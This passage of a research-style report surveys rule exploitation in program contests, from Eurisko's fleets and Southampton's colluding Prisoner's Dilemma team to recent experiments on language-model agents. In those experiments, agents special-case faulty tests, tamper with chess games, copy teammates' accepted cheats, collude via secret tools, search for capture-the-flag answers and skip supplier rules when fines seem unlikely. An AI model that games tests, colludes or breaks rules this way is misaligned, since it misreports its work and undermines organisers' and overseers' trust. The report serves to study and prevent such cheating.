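Agents could not have settled the question from the terms either. OpenAI reserved the right to resolve any ambiguity at its sole discretion, and participants had to waive any right to claim that the rules were ambiguous. These terms protect the organiser in a dispute but don't help an agent decide what to submit. OpenAI's account explains some of the unusual entries it accepted but doesn't describe any specific entry it rejected, so it gives later entrants no example of what was disallowed. During the contest, some participants tried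 to make up for this lack of guidance by building review tools, which helped less experienced entrants check their work against the rules before submitting it.

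## Older contests between programs, and how organisers changed the rules

Organisers were repairing contest rules long before language models competed. In the four cases below, from 1981 to 2005, a person read the rules and turned them into code, so the programs could not misread an instruction, which some entrants in Circle's hackathon may have done. In three of the cases, the organisers changed the rules and held the contest again, which gives some evidence of whether the changes worked.

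### Eurisko's fleets, 1981 and 1982

Trillion Credit Squadron is a tournament for the science-fiction game Traveller in which players design fleets of spaceships and fight each other. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, by the journalist George Johnson (1984), describes hundreds of pages of design rules and a budget of one trillion imaginary credits. The Stanford computer scientist Douglas Lenat entered in 1981 with the help of a program called Eurisko. Lenat's *EURISKO* describes it as a program that learns new heuristics, or rules of thumb. Eurisko designed fleets and tested them against each other in about 10,000 simulated battles.

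*Professor Lenat and EURISKO's Winning Fleet* reproduces an account by the writer K. Eric Drexler, who says the other players laughed at EURISKO's fleet and then lost to it in every round. *The infamous Eurisko fleet from 1981* lists 96 ships, including 75 identical armoured missile ships built from asteroids. At the listed price of about 13 billion credits each, those 75 took up about 98% of the budget.

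Doug Housman, who ran some of the tournaments, gives the best explanation of why this worked. In *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications* (1982), he complains that missiles weighed nothing, cost nothing and never ran out. Some games went on for more than 400 turns without a result. Under these rules, a ship that could survive and keep firing had little need for speed or a big gun. The "Rocks" won, although many people had expected sleek warships to win.

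The fleet was legal, and whether it was gaming depends on what the designers wanted. Housman calls several of the rules unrealistic, which suggests the designers wanted a believable naval battle and not just the fleet most likely to win. Human players stretched the rules too. Some tried to use robots to get around a limit on pilots, and others bought single weapons only because the damage rules made them good at absorbing hits. *Note to Self* (2025), a hobbyist's blog, adds that the 1981 runner-up had a similar fleet, so at least one other entrant found the same weakness, apparently without Eurisko.

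Housman's draft for 1982 would have limited a missile turret to ten turns of fire, set a time limit for each turn and given credit for damaged ships. It also had gaps. Under one clause, abandoned ships "do not count for victory conditions", but the scoring procedure at the end added their full original value to a fleet's losses. It isn't clear which of these changes applied in the 1982 championship. Lenat returned that year with a fast, unarmoured fleet and won again. According to *Note to Self*, the organisers then asked him not to take part in 1983. That left any remaining gaps open to everyone else, but for a hobby tournament it was less work than another revision.

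George Johnson reports that Lenat credited himself with 60% of the 1981 victory and Eurisko with 40%. Lenat is the only source for this split, and nobody can check it. He also said that nobody connected with the program had ever played the game or seen it played, which limits how much human expertise could have gone into the fleet. Even so, the case is weaker evidence of what a program does by itself than it seems when people retell it as a machine's victory over a rulebook.

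### Southampton's team in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 2004

In the early 1980s the political scientist Robert Axelrod made the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma famous with two tournaments between programs. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move, won both. Researchers held a new version of the contest in 2004, and a team from the University of Southampton won it with programs that worked together. The university's *Prisoner's Dilemma Competition won by ECS team* describes a solution that lets agents "collude, rather than compete".

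The team explains its method in a later paper, *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament* (Rogers, Dash and colleagues, 2007). Every team member opened each match with a fixed sequence of moves, which served as a password. If a helper recognised its team's leader, it cooperated for the rest of the match while the leader defected. Helpers cooperated with each other and defected against programs outside the team. The leader played tit-for-tat against outsiders.

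Suppose a tournament uses the MindGames payoffs and has one leader, four helpers and five outsiders that play tit-for-tat. Two programs get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Leaving out the opening moves and each program's match against itself, the scores are as follows.

| Program | Against the leader | Against each helper | Against each outsider | Total per round |
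|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | – | 5 | 3 | 4×5 + 5×3 = 35 |
| Helper | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 + 3×3 + 5×1 = 14 |
| Outsider | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 + 4×1 + 4×3 = 19 |

Without the helpers, the leader and the outsiders would tie at 15. Each helper adds 5 points to the leader's total and 1 to an outsider's, so four helpers put the leader 16 points ahead. This resembles the vote exchanges in Circle's hackathon, except that the helpers get nothing in return.

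#### Passwords in a noisy game

In some of the events, random noise sometimes reversed a program's move. With an error rate of one in ten, two team members using a three-move password would both play it correctly only 53% of the time (0.9 to the sixth power). A longer password would fail more often, but outsiders would be more likely to play a shorter one by chance.

The team solved this with error-correcting codes, which engineers use to send messages over unreliable lines. In 2004 its password took seven moves and still worked if one was wrong, which raised the recognition rate to 72%. A 15-move version for 2005 tolerated three errors and raised the rate to 89%.

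#### Did it break the rules?

According to *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, by Slany and Kienreich, who entered teams of their own, the organisers had invited researchers to enter more than one program, and the call for entries allowed programs to cooperate. The organisers wanted to encourage new research, and the contest did produce some. But the Southampton team's entry defeated the usual purpose of the score, which is to show how well a strategy does against unrelated programs. In the team's own tests with noise, tit-for-tat came only sixth of 18 without helpers.

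A tournament score always depends partly on who else enters. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025) concludes that even tit-for-tat's original victory owed much to a field that happened to suit it. Southampton didn't have to hope for a suitable field, because it supplied about half of one. Rogers and colleagues entered four teams of 28, or 112 programs, and Slany and Kienreich count 223 entries in all. (A press report quoted in *Rumors of Tit-for-Tat's Death Greatly Exaggerated* (2004) gives 60 Southampton programs, but the team's own figure is more reliable.)

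Rogers and colleagues report that their winner scored 13% more than the next competing player. In Slany and Kienreich's table for the league without noise, it scored 117,057 points and the best outsider scored 100,611, a lead of 16%. They assume that more than 100 programs were colluding, but a single team could explain that lead. Over a match of about 200 rounds, each helper can raise its leader's score by up to 800 points relative to an outsider's, so 27 helpers could have produced a lead of 21,600 points.

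#### Limits on entries

The organisers did not apply the invitation evenly. They accepted all 112 of Southampton's programs but only one of the more than 10,000 copies of a helper that Slany and Kienreich submitted. Slany and Kienreich also entered programs under the name of an invented person, Constantin Ionescu, apparently without the organisers noticing.

For 2005 the organisers capped entries at 20 per institution and added a league with one entry per team. The cap reduced the advantage, but the tactic became more common because entrants had now seen it work. Southampton won the noisy event again, by 5%. In the main league without noise, Slany and Kienreich won with a leader and 20 helpers, and representatives of different teams took three of the top four places.

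A limit of one entry works only if the organiser can tell who is behind each entry. Slany points out that he teaches 750 students a year, any of whom could in theory have submitted a helper. Checking the moves for collusion is also unreliable. In the single-entry league, Slany and Kienreich noticed that two low-scoring programs kept cooperating with the winner while it defected against them, as helpers would. They then found that the two programs did the same with Slany and Kienreich's own entry, which they knew was not colluding. The moves that looked like a password were a sequence that a reasonable program might play anyway.

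Other researchers proposed eliminating the weakest programs round by round, expecting the helpers to go out early because they sacrifice their own scores. The payoff table supports this, since the helpers come last. But when Rogers and colleagues simulated the proposal with noise, repeatedly removing the program with the lowest total so far raised a team of three's win rate from 86% to 100%. Noise kept breaking up cooperation between outsiders, while the helpers went on cooperating with each other and finished near the top, so the eliminations removed the team's rivals. A harsher version, which counted only the latest round, cut the team's win rate to 49%.

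### First-day buying in the supply-chain game, 2003

In the Trading Agent Competition's supply-chain game, six programs run rival computer manufacturers for 220 simulated days. They buy parts, assemble PCs and sell them, and the most profitable program wins. A University of Michigan group that included Michael Wellman entered an agent called Deep Maize in 2003 and later analysed the whole tournament (Estelle, Vorobeychik and colleagues, *Strategic Interactions in the TAC 2003 Supply Chain Tournament*).

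The trouble came from the rule that set the price of parts:

price = base price × (1 − ½ × share of the supplier's capacity still free)

On day 0, the first day of the game, all the capacity was available and every part cost half its base price, the lowest price possible. Customers would pay between 75% and 125% of the base price for a finished PC, so buying early looked almost certain to be profitable.

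Buying parts for the whole year on the first day was a sure advantage only if few agents did it. Customer demand varied widely and was unknown on the first day, so if all the agents did this, they could end up with far more parts than they could sell at a profit. Waiting didn't solve the problem, because each large order used up capacity and raised the price for later buyers. An agent called TacTex began its first qualifying game by requesting 8,000 of each part from each supplier. By the second practice round, most agents were placing huge first-day orders. Entrants didn't discuss this on the competition's message boards, possibly because they wanted to keep the advantage to themselves.

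#### Blocking the rush

The Michigan team had designed Deep Maize to respond to changes in demand, which is of little use once all the agents have bought their parts. Between two semifinal rounds, the team programmed Deep Maize to ask each supplier for 85,000 units of each part, or 170 days' worth of production. A supplier had to set aside capacity until Deep Maize answered its offer, so it could make no useful offers to the agents behind Deep Maize in the queue. Deep Maize then accepted only the small part of the order that could arrive by day 30. The game's designers had foreseen such requests and lowered the priority of agents that refused offers, but the team judged the penalty worth accepting. During the first game, an entrant asked in the chat room why it was impossible to get hard disks.

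The rivals that Deep Maize blocked seem to have benefited. Agents lost an average of $17.5 million each in the semifinal group without Deep Maize, but made an average of $7 million each in the group with it. The two groups had different agents and different levels of demand, and the difference across all the semifinal and final games was only marginally significant. Estelle and colleagues therefore ran controlled simulations with versions of their own agent. Each additional agent that bought heavily on the first day reduced the six agents' combined profit by an average of $20.9 million.

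Even so, the simulations settled with four of the six agents buying heavily. None of the six could then do better by changing only its own behaviour, although the group was losing money. This behaviour did not result from a misunderstanding, so stating the rules more clearly would not have stopped it.

#### The storage charge

The first-day rush was legal and profitable for the individual agent, but it crowded out the problems that the organisers wanted researchers to study, such as scheduling a factory and responding to new information. For 2004 the organisers revised the prices, divided the customer market and charged agents for storing parts. When first-day orders stayed high in the qualifying round, they raised the storage charge fivefold. Kiekintveld, Vorobeychik and Wellman report in *An Analysis of the 2004 Supply Chain Management Trading Agent Competition* that first-day orders were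 still 14% higher than in 2003.

To find out whether a different charge would have worked, the three ran 2,670 simulated games over six months. For each level of the charge, they looked for combinations of first-day orders that no agent could gain much by abandoning. At the average charge used in the 2004 tournament, the agents would commit between a third and a half of the suppliers' capacity for the whole game on the first day. Higher charges reduced this share, but the effect faded once the annual charge passed 200% of the parts' value. At 320%, first-day orders still took 30% to 37% of capacity, and almost every agent was losing money. The researchers were aiming for less than about 22%, a level they still considered too high.

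In *Empirical Mechanism Design*, Vorobeychik, Kiekintveld and Wellman (2006) conclude that no reasonable setting would likely have achieved what the organisers wanted. The simulations were limited because all the agents were versions of Deep Maize that differed only in how much they ordered on the first day, and the search covered about a tenth of the possible combinations. But the real agents bought even more than the simulations predicted, so the conclusion probably isn't too pessimistic.

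The charge made stock more expensive to hold, but buying on the first day was still cheap, and most agents in the 2004 final still bought most of their processors then. The new prices ended Deep Maize's method of blocking, which depended on cheap partial deliveries, but an agent called FreeAgent found another. It bought its processors on the first day and blocked its rivals' orders for the less expensive parts. FreeAgent won the final with an average profit of $10.3 million. Deep Maize lost $5.1 million a game and was left with about 12,000 unsold processors, partly because it couldn't get the parts to go with them.

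### A move too far away to store, 1997

In 1997 a graduate class at the University of Texas at Austin held a tournament of five-in-a-row, a larger relative of noughts and crosses, on an infinite board (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018, *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*). Most students wrote programs that searched through possible moves, but one entry used a neural network produced by an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes to many candidates and keeps the ones that score best.

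The network's output could represent very large coordinates, so it could place a mark extremely far from the others. Networks that did this at the start of a game often won, and the algorithm kept them. They won because their opponents expanded their stored copy of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the game.

Lehman and colleagues call these moves "non-existent", but it is unclear why they would be illegal on an infinite board. The weakness was in how the opponents stored the board. A program that keeps every square in memory needs about a trillion squares to include a mark a million squares away along both axes, while a program that lists only the occupied squares needs one more entry. The winning program caused its opponents to fail, whereas agents in MindGames gained rank when others happened to fail.

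Lehman and colleagues don't say how the instructor responded. Limiting the board to a large finite size would have removed the exploit without affecting ordinary play. Disqualifying the program for bad faith would have made less sense, because the program had no information about its opponents' memory.

### Who did the gaming?

The evolutionary algorithm comes closest to gaming that no person devised. A student chose the output format that made distant moves possible, but the selection of winning networks turned those moves into a tactic, and people worked out the reason only afterwards. Nothing in the process represented the organiser's intent, so the network can't have decided to ignore it. In contrast, Lenat did part of Eurisko's search himself, and he knew what he was entering.

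People at Southampton devised the whole scheme, and their programs carried it out. Deep Maize's changes also came from people, who studied rivals' orders and changed the agent overnight. Someone who saw only the moves might have thought the programs had worked out for themselves how to collude or sabotage. A language-model agent can read the rules and devise such a scheme by itself, so the older cases show which gaps in the rules competitors will use, but not how often today's agents would look for them.

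The supply-chain game left records of every agent in the field, so the Michigan group could establish that most of them had joined the rush. There is no comparable record for the five-in-a-row story, which comes from a collection of anecdotes. Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose a "greatest hits" collection of 32. Researchers whose algorithms behaved as intended had nothing to submit, so the collection cannot show how often experiments produce surprises. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers to measure this.

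Eurisko's story went through a similar selection. People retell it because of the program's victories, and few would remember it if it had come ninth in the 1981 war-game tournament. The details have also become less certain with time. *Note to Self*, which tried to check them 44 years later, describes the episode as drifting into legend.

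## Experiments on rivalry, losing and the example of others

Contests can show that competing agents break rules, but to show that competition is the cause, researchers have to compare similar agents doing the same work with and without rivals. Several recent experiments approximate this comparison by varying whether agents compete, are losing or have seen another agent cheat.

### Training models on whatever wins

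El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied the effects of training models to win over an audience. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for electronic goods, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each item, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people, played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the message that most of the audience preferred. In a second version, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

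The table compares the models trained on text feedback to their untrained versions. The gain is the trained model's win rate against the untrained one minus 50%, in percentage points. The last two columns give the share of messages that GPT-4o flagged as misrepresenting a product or spreading disinformation.

| Market | Model | Gain in win rate | Deceptive before training | Deceptive after training |
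|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception usually rose along with success, but by very different amounts. Disinformation nearly tripled in Qwen's social media posts but fell by more than a quarter in Llama's. The abstract reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The 14.0% is a relative increase, equal to about three more misleading pitches per thousand. GPT-4o checked the messages three times, and the share it judged deceptive for the untrained Llama ranged from 1.8% to 2.5%, so a change that small could be due to inconsistent grading.

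The results also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described by age, income and similar facts instead of by biographies. The trained models still won more often and misrepresented products more, but election disinformation did not change on average.

El and Zou compared the trained models only with untrained ones, which is the experiment's main weakness. An audience that rated each message without seeing a rival's might have rewarded the same inventions. The simulated audience also saw only the messages, not the facts behind them, so a false detail, such as a silicone case that the product description never mentioned, could attract buyers without penalty. The experiment therefore shows that training for an audience's approval can encourage deception, even in models instructed to be truthful, but it does not show that rivalry causes it.

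### A debate with one survivor

*The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) added competition through the instructions, without changing the models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4 debated each other over several rounds. In the competitive version, the instructions described a zero-sum game with one winner and warned that the loser would "receive no benefits and will be removed from the platform". The same four models also held an ordinary debate for comparison.

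A language model scored the debaters' conduct. A higher conduct score means more boasting, inflammatory language, attacks on others and flattery. Accuracy is the share of responses that contained the right answer. Where there was no single right answer, Ma and colleagues checked factual claims against search results and scored them from 0 to 1.

| Task | Measure | Ordinary debate | One survivor | One survivor and a fair judge |
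|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with a known answer | Competitive conduct | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| | Accuracy | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Open research questions | Competitive conduct | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.55 |
| | Factual score | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Persuasive essays | Competitive conduct | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.71 |
| | Factual score | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.36 |

The competitive instructions made conduct worse on all three tasks, especially where no answer was clearly right. The fair judge, another agent, commented after each round on whether proposals were correct, clear and new. Its feedback reduced the boasting and restored some of the lost factual quality in the open-ended tasks. But accuracy fell by half on questions with a known answer. Ma and colleagues suggest that the judge discouraged the guesses that a hard search sometimes requires.

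When a judge favoured particular agents regardless of what they wrote, agents used more flattery. When the agents instead voted for the worst proposal, their conduct also improved, but more of them criticised opponents to save themselves as the rounds went on. This is a concern for any contest in which entrants judge each other.

The experiment measures manners and accuracy rather than rule-breaking, because the instructions did not forbid boasting. The instructions also combined a single winner with the threat of removal, so the results don't show the effect of either one alone.

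Asking the agents afterwards did not help to find the cause, because their answers changed with the result they were told. Ma and colleagues told each agent once that it had won and once that it had lost, whatever the real result, and asked why it had competed too hard. OpenAI's o3 blamed the rules in 7% of cases when told it had won and in 86% when told it had lost. Claude Opus 4 blamed them in 42% of cases when told it had won and in 2% when told it had lost.

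### Losing with and without an opponent

In the best-known experiment on cheating to avoid defeat, a chess study from early 2025, Palisade Research told language models to beat Stockfish, an engine far too strong for them. According to *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, often tampered with the game by default. These included OpenAI's o1-preview and o3 and DeepSeek R1. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are not reasoning models, tried something similar only after a hint that normal play would fail.

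All of these models are now old, but later work supports the link between reasoning and specification gaming. In four pairs of open models, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that reasoning training raised the rate of gaming by 32% to 170%.

The models couldn't beat Stockfish fairly, so the chess study can't show whether they cheated because they had a rival or because the task was impossible. Testing models on an impossible task without a rival helps to separate these causes. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave five models 20 small programming tasks with five tests each, one of which contradicted the written specification. The instructions said that a program had to pass all five tests to be accepted, which no correct program could do. Some agents also read that they had already failed several times and received criticism, and others read a threat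 of shutdown.

The two Claude models never cheated. Among the other three (GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen3.7-Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro), the cheating rate was 68% with no added pressure, 86% after the message about repeated failure and 67% after the shutdown threat. A goal that the agent couldn't reach honestly was therefore enough to cause most of the cheating, without a rival or a threat.

The effect of repeated failure is less certain. Ozer and Nti planned to test the two kinds of pressure together, and the combined effect was not significant after correction for multiple tests. They separated the two only after seeing the results. If the effect of repeated failure is real, agents that keep losing in a long tournament may become more likely to cheat, even if the prize and the rivals stay the same.

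### Copying a teammate's cheat

In some contests, agents can also see how others succeeded. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested the effect of such examples in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, fixing each experiment's design and predictions in advance. The agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test. They were instructed not to write code just to satisfy particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task properly.

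Agents in the group experiments were teammates who usually shared a record of each other's code and did not compete for a prize. The results are therefore evidence about imitation, and rivals might behave differently.

#### The first cheats

Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, when the shared record was still empty and they had no example to follow. Vaid traced the difference to a single sentence, given only to the teams, which said that the system would accept their code if it passed the tests they could see. When agents working alone were given this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and no such sentence.

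The sentence did not permit cheating, but it showed the agents that the system would accept a shortcut the written rule forbade. Organisers who publish their grading code give entrants similar information, though entrants may also need it for honest work.

#### Accepted and rejected examples

Among agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. This comparison may exaggerate the effect of the example, because agents were probably more tempted to cheat on some problems than on others, and those problems were also more likely to have a cheat in the record already.

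Vaid avoided this difficulty in later experiments by planting the records. One accepted cheat in the record raised GPT-5.6 Luna's cheating rate from 44% to 96%, GPT-4.1's from 9% to 86%, and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17% to 58%.

Rejecting the cheat only partly stopped other agents from cheating. In one experiment, 96% of agents copied a cheat labelled as accepted. When the record added that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, 68% still copied it. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them (34%) cheated. That experiment had no comparison group of agents who hadn't seen a cheat, so it is unclear how many of the 59 would have cheated anyway.

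Vaid offers two explanations for the copying. Agents may treat the accepted label as permission, which would explain why changing only the label changed the rate. The example also gives agents code that passes a test every honest solution fails, which could explain why so many copied rejected cheats.

The details of a cheat's code also seem to affect whether agents copy it. Agents copied a cheat written by another agent in 48 of 84 cases, but one written by the experimenters in only 11 of 84. Some agents cheated without an example to copy. On one problem, 14% did so after seeing six honest teammates fail, compared with none of those with an empty record.

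#### Differences between models and problems

Every OpenAI model Vaid tested, and two small open models, cheated more when they could see an accepted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid also cites an experiment by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates far more often than GPT-5.5 did. An organiser therefore can't assume that a model that behaves well in one setting will behave well in another.

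The choice of problem made an even bigger difference in Vaid's networks of 256 agents, where one planted agent always cheated and each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds on one problem, while all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the other. The evidence is narrow for a total of 20,111 agents, since about 80% of them used GPT-5.6 Luna and all the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test.

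#### A smaller effect in another experiment

*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026) found much less imitation. The researchers gave 420 teams similar impossible programming tasks and added a scripted teammate to each team. When this teammate stayed silent, 62.9% of agents cheated. The rate was 66.2% when the teammate said it had cheated, and 55.7% when it said it had left the faulty test failing and explained why.

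The averages hide large differences between the seven models. Two Claude models never cheated. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash nearly always did, so a cheating teammate could hardly raise their rates. DeepSeek V4 Pro had more room to change, and its rate rose from 78% to 98% after the cheating message and fell to 45% after the honest one. GPT-5.6 Sol never read the message. It had usually written the expected answer into its code before the teammate posted anything.

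The two experiments also gave agents different kinds of examples. Vaid's agents saw working code for their own problem, often labelled as accepted by the system. The scripted teammate in the other experiment only described what it had done on a different task. A general remark that cheating is normal seems to persuade agents much less than a ready solution that has visibly succeeded.

A public leaderboard provides a similar sign of success, and in OpenAI's Parameter Golf some agents copied high-scoring entries that turned out to be invalid. But agents might treat rivals differently from teammates. An agent might be more eager to copy a rival that is beating it, or less willing to trust the rival's code.

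An honest teammate's warning can also reduce cheating, but its timing matters. When an unlabelled record included one cheater, 61 of Vaid's 80 agents cheated without a warning and 12 did after one. In another experiment, 82% still cheated after a warning because the record showed that the system had accepted the cheat. Rivals may have less reason than teammates to believe a warning, since the sender could gain if they give up a successful method.

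### Does a prize make agents cheat?

None of these experiments varies a prize while keeping everything else the same. Vaid's first experiment included a condition in which the accepted cheat had a higher score, which is a little like a leaderboard. But the paper's main text gives no separate result for that condition, and the agents also saw the cheat itself, so imitation would be hard to rule out.

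Two other studies come closer to testing the effect of having something to gain. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026), twelve models acted as a company's purchasing assistant. A rule required certified suppliers, the cheapest of which charged $5,200. An uncertified supplier charged $2,800, so breaking the rule would save the company $2,400.

When the instructions stated the requirement without mentioning a penalty, ten of the twelve models always obeyed, even though disobeying could have saved money. The researchers then added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400. Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100% to 34% and Gemma 4's from 100% to 48%, although five models still always obeyed. Since the saving hadn't changed, the new information about enforcement apparently led some models to treat the rule as a cost to weigh against the saving. However,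 the agents had no rivals, and their employer would have kept the money.

Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion in Competing LLM Agents with Secret Tools*, studied rivals in two games. They offered the agents secret tools for colluding and described the tools as unfair and harmful to others. The agents still colluded whenever this gave them an advantage. This is evidence that agents will use unfair means to gain an advantage, but weaker evidence that they will break rules to do so, because an agent could reasonably think that a tool the experimenters gave it is allowed, even if it is unfair.

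A direct test would give agents the same task and the same forbidden shortcut under four sets of instructions: no rivals and no prize, a prize for reaching a target alone, rivals with a ranking but no prize, and rivals with a prize. Agents would not see each other's work, which would rule out imitation. The task would also need an honest solution, so that agents would not have to cheat to succeed.

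Testing whether a prize increases cheating would be cheap. Ozer and colleagues paid about $51 in model fees for their 1,260 agents. If 7% of agents cheated without a prize, as in Vaid's experiment with agents working alone, about 240 agents in each group would usually be enough to detect a rise to 15%.

With fixed instructions, this test could show only whether an agent behaves differently after reading about a prize. In a hackathon like Circle's, the prize may also change what owners tell their agents to do, and measuring that would require an experiment that includes the owners.

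## Experiments on clearer rules and stronger checks

Organisers usually can't choose which models enter a contest, but they can rewrite the rules and change what the software checks. In several experiments, researchers kept the models and tasks the same but forbade an exploit, gave agents permission to give up, or removed the opportunity to cheat. Other experiments measured how well agents follow ordinary rules, because a ban won't stop an agent that is unable to comply. Nearly all the agents worked alone, and none was competing for a prize.

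### Loopholes in eight settings

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built eight settings, including the one in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 summarised an empty text file. In another, a model working in sales has one day left to meet its quota and can do so only by recording invalid sales. In a third, a customer service agent has to give every customer a link for rating its work. A single missing link is weak evidence of gaming, so the researchers compared how often a model left it out for rude and friendly customers, and counted the difference as gaming.

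Every leading model tested gamed most of the settings at least some of the time. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. These models are now old, so the ranking matters less than the evidence about training. Reasoning training uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and learns from the attempts that score well. This training raised gaming by an average of 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Models may have learned to game from coding problems, which are common in this training. Part of the rise could also come from greater ability, because some models had trouble getting far enough in the file task before the training to exploit it.

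In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman gave 13 models long tasks, such as processing data or searching logs, that had both an honest solution and a shortcut. Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1-Zero's architecture and early training but had much less reinforcement learning, used an exploit in only 0.6% of runs. The two DeepSeek models completed similar shares of the tasks, 78% and 81%, so ability is a less likely explanation for the gap in their exploit rates. They also differ in other parts of their later training, so reinforcement learning may not account for the whole gap.

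### Forbidding the exploit

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues then added a ban on the specific exploit to each setting, for example telling the customer service agent not to share the link selectively. Gaming fell for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. Gaming nearly disappeared in the sales setting but fell much less in the coding ones. The researchers expect such bans to work less well in practice, because an organiser rarely knows every exploit in advance.

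A larger experiment, *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), tested 22 models on 23 capture-the-flag tasks, which are security puzzles whose solution is a hidden piece of text called the flag. The models had a web search tool. The researchers counted it as cheating if an agent looked for a published solution or searched the test system's own files for the answer. One version of the instructions didn't mention cheating. Another had a short ban, which included the sentence "Do not search the internet for the flag or solution." The strictest version listed the forbidden actions, warned that the test was monitored and threatened automatic failure.

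| Instructions | Tried to cheat | Passed after cheating | Passed honestly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 33.0% | 15.4% | 26.1% |
| Short ban | 18.6% | 6.2% | 36.0% |
| Detailed ban with warnings | 8.5% | 2.2% | 34.4% |

The first version gave agents a search tool and no rule against using it, so an agent could reasonably have thought that looking things up was allowed. The short ban removed that ambiguity, and attempts to look up answers fell by almost half. The remaining attempts were rule violations. Honest passes rose by ten percentage points, partly because some agents had been looking up answers to puzzles they could solve themselves.

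The detailed ban more than halved the remaining attempts, but it is unclear whether the list, the monitoring or the threat was responsible. Web lookups fell from 161 tasks without a ban to 25 with the detailed one, but searches of the test system's files rose from 15 to 20, even though the ban named these too. Seven models that had not searched those files before did so under the detailed ban.

Each model attempted each task only once per version, and Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that a difference of up to four tasks for one model could be chance. Claude Opus 4.8's drop from 15 attempts to cheat without a ban to none under the detailed ban is well outside that range. Its honest passes rose from 8 to 20 under the short ban but fell to 14 under the detailed one. That could mean the harsh wording also discouraged legitimate work, but one drop of this size among 22 models isn't strong evidence.

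#### Missing rules and rules that are too broad

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found similar gaps in its own instructions. Its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that CAISI had not told models that they couldn't look up answers to tasks in Cybench, the collection from which Kouremetis and colleagues took their tasks. CAISI found that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 had solved some tasks by looking up the answers.

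Hamin and Edelman report that at least 0.3% of Cybench runs succeeded through cheating, compared with 15.4% in the table. CAISI tested older models, which had to search with general coding tools. It also counted only solutions that came from cheating, whereas Kouremetis and colleagues counted any pass in a run that included an attempt to cheat. The two figures therefore don't show how much more today's models cheat.

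CAISI had also written a rule that was too broad. In tests on known software flaws, it had forbidden models to look up any further details about the flaw, although it considered downloading the program's source code normal research. The new rule allows the download and forbids only published analyses and ready-made attacks. Another new rule requires the agent to use the flaw named in the task, because some agents had produced the required result in other ways. CAISI now recommends stating "all and only the rules that evaluators intend to enforce". An unenforced ban puts the agents that obey it at a disadvantage. The clearer rules also led CAISI's automatic reviewers to raise fewer false alarms.

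Leaving out rules can also cause harm when there is no test to cheat on. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers removed the restrictions from a business agent's instructions but kept the model and data the same. The agent then contacted as many as 220 people in one run, although only 14 were eligible.

### When the test contradicts the instructions

A ban is harder to follow if the grader rewards the banned behavior. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) creates this conflict by changing the tests in existing programming tasks so that they contradict the task descriptions. For instance, if the description implies that a function should return 4, a changed test might require 5. As in the earlier experiments with faulty tests, no correct program can pass, so the benchmark counts every pass as cheating.

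One experiment tested four sets of instructions on 103 short coding tasks. The loosest told agents to follow the description, pass all the tests and leave the tests unchanged. The next loosest dropped the requirement to pass all the tests. GPT-5 and o3 cheated more than 85% of the time under both. The strictest told agents to stop and explain if a test was flawed, and not to write code to fit the flawed test. This reduced the cheating rate to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3, without a significant effect on ordinary, solvable tasks.

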